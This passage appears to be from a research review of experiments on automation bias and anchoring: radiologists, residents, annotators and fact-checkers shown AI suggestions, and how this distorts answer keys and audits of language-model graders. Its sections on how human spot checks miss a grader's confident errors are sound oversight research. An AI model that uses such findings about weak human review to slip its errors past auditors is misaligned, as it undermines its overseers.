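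By staging the AI, the researchers could make sure it was wrong often enough to study. But the errors did not come from a real system, and 30% is a high error rate for a product in clinical use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that experiments of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The experiment is good evidence that a trusted wrong category can mislead even a specialist, but weak evidence of how often that happens in a hospital.

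### A probability beside a chest X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used a real AI system with its naturally occurring errors. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present. The AI's probability and the patient's clinical history each appeared on the screen in only some readings.

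The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, a different 15 under each of the four combinations of with or without the AI and with or without the patient's history. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. Estimating how much weight radiologists give the AI's number requires the same person's ratings of the same patient with and without it, which the second and third versions provide.

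Agarwal and colleagues also gave participants the system's performance figures and showed them fifty X-rays with its output. This gave the radiologists a realistic chance to learn when the system was wrong, which ten successes in a row would not have done.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18.3%, from about 21 percentage points to 17. If every radiologist had moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's probability, the weight of advice would be about 0.18, well below the general practitioners' 0.54.

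This movement did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their average error was 22.6 points without the AI, and the change with it was indistinguishable from zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and fell when it gave one in the middle of the scale. The AI also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been correctly confident that there was nothing to see.

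### How much weight would have been right?

To judge these movements, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, which says how a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often it gives a certain prediction to patients who have the condition than to patients who don't. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds by that strength gives her new odds. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, and the researchers added a weight to each part:

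log(new odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

For a radiologist who follows Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence should count only what it adds to her own reading. She and the AI look at the same X-ray, so if both have noticed the same shadow, the AI's high probability partly repeats what she already knows. A radiologist who doesn't adjust for this overlap is treating the AI's output as independent evidence.

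In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They made two mistakes, which can have opposite effects. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain condition and the AI's probabilities are accurate on average.

- A radiologist is undecided at 50%, and the AI gives 5%. If the AI's evidence is new to her, Bayes' rule takes her down to about 23%. With the estimated weights she stops at 42%, so she has moved too little.
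- A radiologist is fairly sure that the condition is absent and says 10%. The AI gives 40%, but only because of a shadow that she has already examined and dismissed. The AI adds nothing, so she should stay at 10%. With the estimated weights she goes up to 17%.

In the second case she gives the AI about a quarter of full weight and still moves too far. (A little of the rise comes from the 0.88, which would take her to 13% without any AI.) The researchers also use double counting to explain the harm from uncertain predictions. A person who only underweights good evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the evidence can't make her decisions worse on average. The AI did make readings worse when its predictions were in the middle of its range, so underweighting can't be the only mistake.

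The finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight is better supported than the finding about independence. If the model instead assumes that radiologists allow correctly for the overlap, b rises to 0.53 and d to 1.02, so the AI still gets about half the weight of their own reading. The independence model fits far better than this alternative, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. Ordinary anchoring would also produce similar results. A radiologist who moves 18% of the way to whatever number is on the screen goes from 50% to 42% in the first example and from 10% to 15% in the second, almost exactly what the model predicts. It is therefore hard to tell from such data whether she miscounted the evidence or was drawn to the number.

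The benchmark also depends on the five specialists. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists when they had the clinical history, so it would deserve less weight. Combining the AI with a radiologist's reading still improved on the AI alone by that standard, so ignoring the AI would also have been a mistake.

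### How both results can hold

A reviewer can move far toward a wrong score and still give the grader's scores too little weight overall, because the reviewer has to choose a weight without knowing which scores are wrong. For example, a reviewer who should give a grader 80% of the weight but gives it only 50% still moves halfway toward the grader's score each time that score is badly wrong.

The mammogram experiment shows this, if the copying model is roughly right. The inexperienced readers would have scored an estimated 49% alone. They scored about 62% with suggestions that were right in 28 of 40 cases, and would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion without looking at the mammogram. Although wrong suggestions sharply reduced their accuracy, they would have done better on average by following the AI more. The suggestions did not help the very experienced readers, whose estimated accuracy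 was about 72% alone and 71% with them.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings by 140 of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, across 15 findings. The AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the specialists' probability. It increased their error by 6.6 points when it was off by 60 to 80 points, and by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Only 371 of roughly 215,000 readings were in that last group, so they barely affect the average.

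This explains part of the conflict, but a large difference remains even when only cases where the AI was wrong are compared. If the radiologists in the worst cases would otherwise have been about right, an extra error of 17 points means they moved only about a fifth of the way to the AI's number. That is close to the 18% for all cases and much less than the copying in the mammogram experiment.

Some of the effect probably comes from the form of the answer. A reader can move a probability slightly, say from 10% to 25%, but can only change a category by a whole step. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that category 3 is right and a 35% chance that it is 4. If the AI suggests 4, she will switch as long as she thinks that suggestion is at least about one and a half times as likely when 4 is right as when 3 is right. If the correct category is 3, a small change in her opinion has made her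 answer wrong. When many cases are close calls, a small influence on readers' opinions can cause a large fall in the share of correct categories.

A third experiment supports this, because it used a real system's categories and no run of perfect suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI, after secretly shifting its category by one in 30% of cases. When readers saw the category before deciding, they followed the wrong one in 65 of 180 cases (36%). That rate is somewhat inflated, because a reader might have chosen that category anyway. The rate fell to 18% when a heatmap showed which part of the image had influenced the AI, although practice could explain some of the fall if the heatmaps came last.

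Accuracy can also fall sharply when the AI's errors are real rather than staged. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 14 cases where the system missed the cancer, radiologists without AI detected 71% of the cancers, while those with AI detected only 39%. In 14 other cases where the system raised a false alarm, radiologists with AI did better, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% for those without it. Eye-tracking suggested that radiologists searched less when the system had failed to mark the right area.

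The chest X-ray data show the opposite pattern. The AI did harm when its probability was 20 points or more too high, but probabilities that were 20 to 60 points too low still reduced the radiologists' error by two to three points. The difference may come from how a miss appears on the screen. A probability of 30% for a finding that is present is too low, but it may still exceed the radiologist's own estimate and move her in the right direction. A missing mark gives her one less reason to look but no number to move toward, so the harm it does is automation bias without anchoring.

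### Residents shown a language model's risk estimates

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents with 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT wrote each case as a text report, and two radiologists checked it and agreed on the right answer. Each report gave the AI's estimated risk of cancer as a percentage, with a short interpretation. In one version the percentage fitted the case, and in the other the researchers made it wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, chosen at random.

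Right and wrong estimates therefore appeared beside the same cases, so the concern about case difficulty in the mammogram experiment does not apply here. The residents gave each case a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next. A category counted as correct if it fell in the right group (1–2, 3 or 4–5).

| Residents | Answer | Correct with right estimate | Correct with wrong estimate | Difference in points |
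|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (years 1–3) | Category | 57.3% | 38.7% | 18.7 |
| Early (years 1–3) | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | Category | 88.0% | 85.3% | 2.7 |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

The effect on the early residents was most serious when the patient had cancer and the AI estimated a low risk. In those cases, they recommended the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. Of the residents who chose the right category despite being shown a wrong estimate, 19.4% still followed the estimate when they recommended the next step.

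Dusunceli Atman and colleagues calculate that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among advanced residents. This overstates the protection because they counted a case as automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong one, and a resident who knows less will sometimes give that answer without the AI's influence. The early residents got the category wrong in 43% of cases even when the AI was right. The fall in accuracy is a fairer measure because it compares each group with itself. The intervals around the two groups' falls do not overlap for the next step (17 to 47 points and −9 to 11), but they do for the category, so the evidence for protection is weaker there.

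The near-zero effect among the advanced residents is not a safe estimate for other settings, because each group had only ten residents and the task was unusually easy to check. The report described the findings in words, so a resident who had learned which descriptions belong to which category could work out the answer and compare it with the AI's. With a mammogram, she would first have to interpret the image. The advanced residents clearly noticed the AI's errors, since their median confidence in its estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The early residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

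### What expertise changes

In every experiment here that compares novices with experts, novices follow wrong advice more, as the less experienced pathologists seemed to. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has the cleanest comparison, because its nine readers also rated the same brain scans without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI, so higher accuracy alone can't explain the experts' resistance. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

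Yu and colleagues studied a much larger group and found no such advantage. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology nor prior use of AI tools predicted whether the AI would make a radiologist more or less accurate. A model based on all three predicted which radiologists would benefit more, but those radiologists improved by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale and the others by 0.09.

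The measures differ, however. Yu and colleagues looked at the overall change in accuracy, and a person can be strongly influenced without any overall change. A novice who is right half the time and often copies an AI that is also right half the time ends up no more or less accurate, and neither does an expert who ignores the AI. The comparison also included few real novices. The participants were practising radiologists, and the less experienced half had up to six years' experience, whereas the inexperienced mammogram readers averaged five months.

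The results suggest that basic training in the task removes much of the anchoring effect and that further years of experience remove less. Among the six Milan radiologists, the least experienced pair followed the shifted category in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Expertise seems to protect most where a trained person can work out the answer independently, as the advanced residents could from a written report. When the suggested category for a real mammogram was wrong, the five readers with almost 11 years' experience still gave the wrong category more than half the time. By the copying estimate, they would have been right in nearly three quarters of these cases without the suggestion.

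## Annotators reviewing labels suggested by a language model

Annotators sort text into categories so that researchers can count the texts in each category or use them to train and test software. To save time, a project can have a language model suggest labels for annotators to correct. If researchers then grade the model against the corrected labels, they are comparing it partly with its own suggestions.

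*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The texts came from recorded community conversations. In the main data set, New Yorkers discussed the help they found during the COVID-19 pandemic and how they decided whether to get vaccinated. Annotators read a quote and ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Employers" if the speaker's job had influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

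### Three ways of showing the suggestions

The control group saw only the quote and the form. Each of the other annotators also saw labels chosen by OpenAI's GPT-4, shown in one of three ways: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or coloured highlighting on the suggested labels in the form.

| Votes needed, out of five | GPT-4's labels that the control group chose | GPT-4's labels that annotators chose when they saw them |
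|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three displays. At the usual threshold of three votes, the displays differed by only six points, so neither disclosing the AI nor highlighting its choices made much difference. Highlighting produced the most unanimous votes (38%), and Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the interface can affect how strongly people follow suggestions. But they tested the 38% against the control group's 8%, not against the other displays. A majority chose 65% of the suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1, a somewhat weaker result.

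The suggestions probably changed the majority vote more than they changed each annotator's choices. For example, raising every annotator's chance of choosing a label from 45% to 70% raises the chance of a majority from 41% to 84%. Voting filters out individual mistakes, but not an influence that all five voters share. The table implies that a single annotator chose one of GPT-4's labels between 30% and 54% of the time without seeing the suggestions, and between 65% and 78% of the time with them. These ranges are wide because the number of labels with only one or two votes is unknown. Under the copying model used above for the mammogram readers, the suggestions made annotators add between a quarter and two thirds of the GPT-4 labels they would otherwise have left out.

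Seeing the model's suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 quotes. When annotators saw the suggestions as text, it had 19 quotes and tied for second.

Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Suggestions saved time in other projects. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), which concerns opinions about particular features of a product or service, they cut the time per example by about 30%.

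Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and reported understanding the task and the community better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. Those checks used labels that nearly everyone had agreed on beforehand, so they could show that annotators were still reading, but not whether annotators were deferring to the suggestions on difficult quotes.

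### A better score from the same model

Schroeder and colleagues then used the annotators' majority labels as an answer key and computed GPT-4's F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number of labels in the model's list and the key. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's key and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions.

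GPT-4's score rose most on "Health Education & Support", by 0.56 (from 0.20 to 0.76). This rise is probably partly due to chance, because it is the largest of 20 changes and only 13 quotes had that label in the control group's key. The average rise of 0.32 is a better guide. GPT-4's score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was already 0.81 and did not change.

Showing annotators a model's labels can raise the model's F1 even though its output stays the same. In an invented example, annotators working alone give a label to 20 of 100 quotes. The model also gives it to 20 quotes, including ten of the same ones, so its F1 is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. The annotators then see the model's labels and accept six of the ten they had left out. The answer key now has 26 labels, 16 of which match the model's, and F1 rises to 2 × 16 / (20 + 26) = 0.70. If the six added labels are wrong, the model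 is no better than its first score suggested, and F1 rose only because the annotators accepted its errors.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist a model's suggestions more than crowdworkers do. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. When the experts worked alone, 44% of GPT-4's topics matched theirs, and GPT-4 found 58% of the topics they assigned. When they started from GPT-4's suggestions, the figures were 71% and 80%. F1 rose from about 0.50 to 0.75, an increase nearly as large as the crowdworkers'. Some of the rise could be ordinary disagreement between experts, because there were only four interviews and different experts labelled the same interview with and without help. The experts worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

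### Did the suggestions improve the labels?

The six extra labels in the invented example may also be correct labels that the annotators had missed. If so, 0.50 understated the model's performance and 0.70 is more accurate. Annotators can easily miss labels when a form has 20 boxes and the quote is a rambling paragraph of speech. A suggestion prompts the annotator to consider a box she had skipped, and she can still leave it empty. The control group's key was also far from a gold standard, since annotators working alone had shown only low to medium agreement in a preliminary test.

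Suggestions can help. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which 17 clinical research staff searched patients' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. With the AI's help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds and accuracy improved.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that suggestions changed the labels, but not whether they reminded annotators of labels they had missed or unduly influenced their judgment. Whether a speaker's remark counts as "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" is partly a matter of opinion. A second control group would have shown how much two unassisted keys differ, and including deliberately wrong suggestions would have shown how often people accept them. The community workers who wrote the list of labels had also applied it to quotes from the conversations, so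 their labels might have provided a third opinion to compare with the two keys.

The suggestions were also categories, not numbers. As with the mammogram categories, a tick doesn't show how far the annotator's opinion moved, so the results can't be used to calculate how far seeing a score out of ten would shift a reviewer's own score.

A much older experiment did test whether the assisted key was better. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser. This produced three answer keys. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the grammatical link and its type right,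 measured against each key.

| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each scored higher than the other against the key made from its own output. If the students had only been accepting correct analyses that a human would have missed, it should have mattered less which parser's output they started from.

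A fifth student then judged the words on which the keys differed, without knowing where each version came from. The judges preferred the human key to the parser-based ones in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. When a student had approved an analysis that only one parser produced, the judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had produced it, the preference was close to even. So most of the approved analyses that were unique to one parser were mistakes, while those the parsers shared were about as good as the human ones. Modern language models are much more capable than these parsers, and more of their unexpected labels may be right, but the method would work equally well for them.

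News articles provide another test, because their publishers' political leanings offer an imperfect outside standard. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 crowdworkers to each label three short news extracts as left, centre or right. The crowdworkers then saw a GPT model's label with an explanation and answered again. They changed only 51 of 372 answers, but their agreement with GPT rose from 61% to 72%, so about a quarter of the initial disagreements disappeared.

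GPT matched the publishers' leanings in 49% of cases. It would have scored 61% if graded against the crowdworkers' first answers and 72% if graded against their final answers. The crowdworkers' own agreement with the publishers' leanings stayed at 47% overall, because it rose from 68% to 76% where GPT's label matched the publisher's and fell from 26% to 18% where it did not. Their confidence rose by the same amount in both cases, so it would not have shown which changes were for the worse.

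The explanations seem to have mattered too. People changed 20% of their answers after a three-point explanation and 8% after a one-sentence explanation. The two kinds of explanation sometimes came with different labels, but the labels were the same on most articles.

### Experiments that found little effect

Whether showing suggested labels does harm can depend on what people use the labels for. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o at TREC, an annual comparison of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST. Professional assessors grade how relevant a passage is to a query from 0 to 3, so the model's grades are numeric scores. For some queries, the assessors worked without the model. For others, the model first removed the passages it had graded 0. For a third set, the model did the same,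 and the assessors also saw its grades for the remaining passages.

The researchers ranked 77 sets of search results by the assessors' grades and by the model's, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order. For individual queries, the average agreement was 0.55 without the model, 0.62 when the model only removed passages and 0.72 when the assessors could see its grades. The rise from 0.62 to 0.72 may not be due entirely to the visible grades, because the assessors chose which queries to judge and each condition had a different set of about 30. When the researchers averaged over all the queries, agreement was between 0.87 and 0.89 in every condition, so seeing the grades hardly affected how the systems ranked overall. This is reassuring for a competition between search systems but not for a spot check, which has to find individual answers that the grader has misjudged.

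In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists corrected a language model's draft of the data in each cancer pathology report, then extracted the data from 196 cases again without the draft. Their agreement with each other hardly changed. Anchoring on the same draft should make two people agree more, so this is some evidence against strong anchoring. But the pathologists were extracting facts from a written report and agreed most of the time even without the draft, so the draft could not have raised their agreement much. The comparison also doesn't show how closely either pathologist's answers matched the model's.

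In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts and agreed with them 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. This is the most direct contrast with the results of Schroeder and colleagues, because emotion is as subjective as the topics in the New York conversations. However, the annotators had already practised with the model's labels in view, and may have learned how it tends to label texts.

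People also reject suggestions that are plainly poor. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) concerns FrameNet, a database of the situations that words evoke and the roles within them. The annotators in the study accepted only 7% of the automatic annotations unchanged, discarded 20% and edited the rest. An edited annotation can still be closer to the machine's version than one written from scratch.

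### Rubber-stamping, and what else to ask of people

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn of a "Rubber-Stamp Effect" when people verify a language model's relevance labels. As assessors tire of the repetitive task, they start to agree passively with the model. The evaluation then appears to have human backing but mostly repeats the model's labels.

They also show why independent labels are needed. They reordered TREC search results using the same language-model grader that would later score them. The grader then scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, but human assessors scored them only 0.68 to 0.72. The gap would probably have been smaller if the assessors had started from the grader's labels.

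Dietz and colleagues propose measuring rubber-stamping by comparing labels people made alone with labels they verified. They propose preventing it by planting wrong labels among the model's suggestions and rewarding annotators for catching them. They also suggest dividing complicated judgments into smaller steps, with reasons at each step, and holding a yearly competition in which new human labels test the latest language-model graders.

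In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 annotators checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of numbers that broke the rules for what to count. A reviewer could therefore pass a vigilance test made of obvious planted errors and still miss subtle ones. The study had no group working without suggestions, so some annotators might have broken the same rules on their own.

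The experiment also tested ways of making reviewers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no detectable effect, and it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. When annotators had to type in the correct figure, they flagged fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. People who were more sceptical of AI, as measured a week earlier, caught more of its mistakes.

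In a later post, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz argues that having people label a test set without seeing the model's scores removes the anchoring, but the work is still hard and tedious. People interpret a complex marking scheme differently, and their criteria shift as they read more answers. She prefers to have experts decide which facts a good answer must contain and let the language model search the answers for those facts.

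This uses people for the part that needs expertise, but someone must still check whether the model really found the facts it reports, and that reviewer again sees the model's verdict. The list of facts also needs protection from anchoring. In an earlier stage of the experiment by Choi and colleagues, two experts drew up a list of topics using GPT-4's suggestions, and they mostly grouped or deleted its topics instead of adding their own. GPT-4's list had missed five topics that two other experts, working without it, considered important.

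## Fact-checkers shown an AI rater's verdict

The experiment closest to a spot check of a language-model grader comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, with varying amounts of help from an AI rater that had checked the same sentences. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the truth.

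The AI rater was a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences.

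The human raters were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking, and they could also search the web. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote.

### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, so people had a chance to improve on it. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences while shown different parts of the AI's output. Raters who saw any of the output also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

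| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with an explanation | 78–83% | 53–57% | 69–71% |
| Verdict alone | 78–83% | 53–57% | 69–71% |
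| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Quotes, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotes, explanation, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

The ranges and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's regression results and overall averages.

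Showing the quotes, explanation and verdict together had the largest effect in both directions. If this display only ever moved people toward the AI's verdict, then when the AI was right, about half of the raters who would have been wrong switched to the right verdict (14.7 of 28.7 points). When it was wrong, about a quarter of those who would have been right switched to the wrong one (16.5 of 61.5 points). This second figure is the automation bias rate that matters for a spot check. It is much higher than the pathologists' 7%, which included cases where the error was impossible. Raters showed some judgment, since they followed right verdicts about twice as readily as wrong ones.

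Adding the AI's confidence to the full display changed accuracy by only a point or two, even though that confidence was never above 62% on these sentences and the screen described even 65% as "low".

Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with something else, such as an explanation or a confidence figure, but the evidence that the addition matters is thin. When the AI was wrong, raters scored roughly 4 to 8 points lower with the verdict alone, which was not statistically significant, and about 9 points lower with the verdict and a confidence figure, which was barely significant. The two displays may be equally harmful.

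Showing the quotes without an explanation or verdict was the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The AI may have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, and raters who saw only the quotes had to draw their own conclusions. But in a later round, when the same pool of raters had become better at the task, the quotes made no detectable difference, and the full display with the AI's confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

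Offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right did not solve the problem either. Where the AI was wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy to 67.1%, but those who saw the quotes, explanation and verdict were still right only about 40% of the time. Raters also took longer with every display than with none.

### More accurate raters, less accurate audits

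The argument for showing the verdict is that the AI is usually right. With the quotes, explanation and verdict, raters gained 14.7 points when the AI was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong, so showing all three helps overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. This AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences. The display would probably still help overall, but by less than these figures suggest, because unassisted raters have less room to improve on easy sentences. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for people checking court files. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the right ones than they lost by following the others.

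However, an audit exists to find the AI's errors, and the AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences. At the rates in the table, an unassisted rater would catch 68 of those errors, and a rater who saw the quotes, explanation and verdict would catch 50.

The display also distorts the estimate of how often the AI is wrong. An auditor without the true labels would count how often raters disagree with the AI. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a rater disagrees either when she correctly rejects a wrong verdict or when she mistakenly rejects a right one. Ignoring the few sentences that raters declined to judge, the results would be:

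- with nothing from the AI, raters disagree on 42% of sentences
- with search results and quotes, 38%
- with quotes, explanation and verdict, 26%.

The AI's true error rate was 39.5%. Seeing the verdict therefore made individual raters slightly more accurate but made the audit's estimate of that rate much less accurate. Unassisted raters came close to the true rate partly by luck, because the errors they missed and their false alarms nearly cancelled out. In a sample where the AI was right far more often, false alarms would outnumber missed errors, and the auditor would have to correct for the raters' mistakes.

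### Rating separately and combining the results

Jain and colleagues also tested a method that kept the AI's ratings separate from people's. They accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of people who hadn't seen its output. This method was right on 89.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for unassisted people. Accuracy was 91.3% when the people rating the less certain sentences saw the search results and quotes. When people rated every sentence with the AI's help, they were more accurate than unassisted people but never more accurate than the AI.

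The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due more to practice than to the quotes. The raters with quotes worked later, and the researchers let people from the earlier experiments take part again. When the researchers later ran both versions at the same time, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them. It was slightly lower, about 89%, when the people had seen the AI's verdict. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates all the combined figures a little.

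Combining ratings in this way gives better labels, but it does not audit the AI. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so no person would review them. These make up about three quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy. To measure how often a confident grader is wrong, people also have to review a random sample of its confident verdicts.

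The method also needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The combination of people and model was right 69.3% of the time, and the model alone 68.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

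Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger possible gain from combining human and AI answers but did not achieve it. Across 3,957 questions, the majority answer of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either source gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, type of confidence and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

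### More experiments with a model's answers on screen

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting its top answer. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

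| Majority answer of three people | Correct when the model was wrong, unassisted | Correct when the model was wrong, assisted | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Partly completed tasks (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Showing people candidate answers lowered their overall accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%, so the net benefit found in the fact-checking experiment does not always occur. Some of the questions were about whether an AI agent's plan was safe. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when shown candidate answers and 84.9% when given partly completed tasks. With assistance, they were better at recognising safe ones.

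The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, not as proof that the help caused the changes. On the factual questions, the models that helped people had no web search, while the models used to decide which questions were "model wrong" did. This difference may explain part of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one set of factual questions, but not the result for unsafe plans.

Xu and colleagues found no such harm when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's first answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Without help, people got only 28.4% of these questions right, so there were few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change, and the second suggestion was sometimes right. But raters tended to fix on the first suggestion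 and discount the second.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and an invented language after talking with a model that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant (73% compared with 69%). In the fact-checking experiment, showing people two opposing outputs likewise removed the harm, but it also removed the benefit.

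### Critiques

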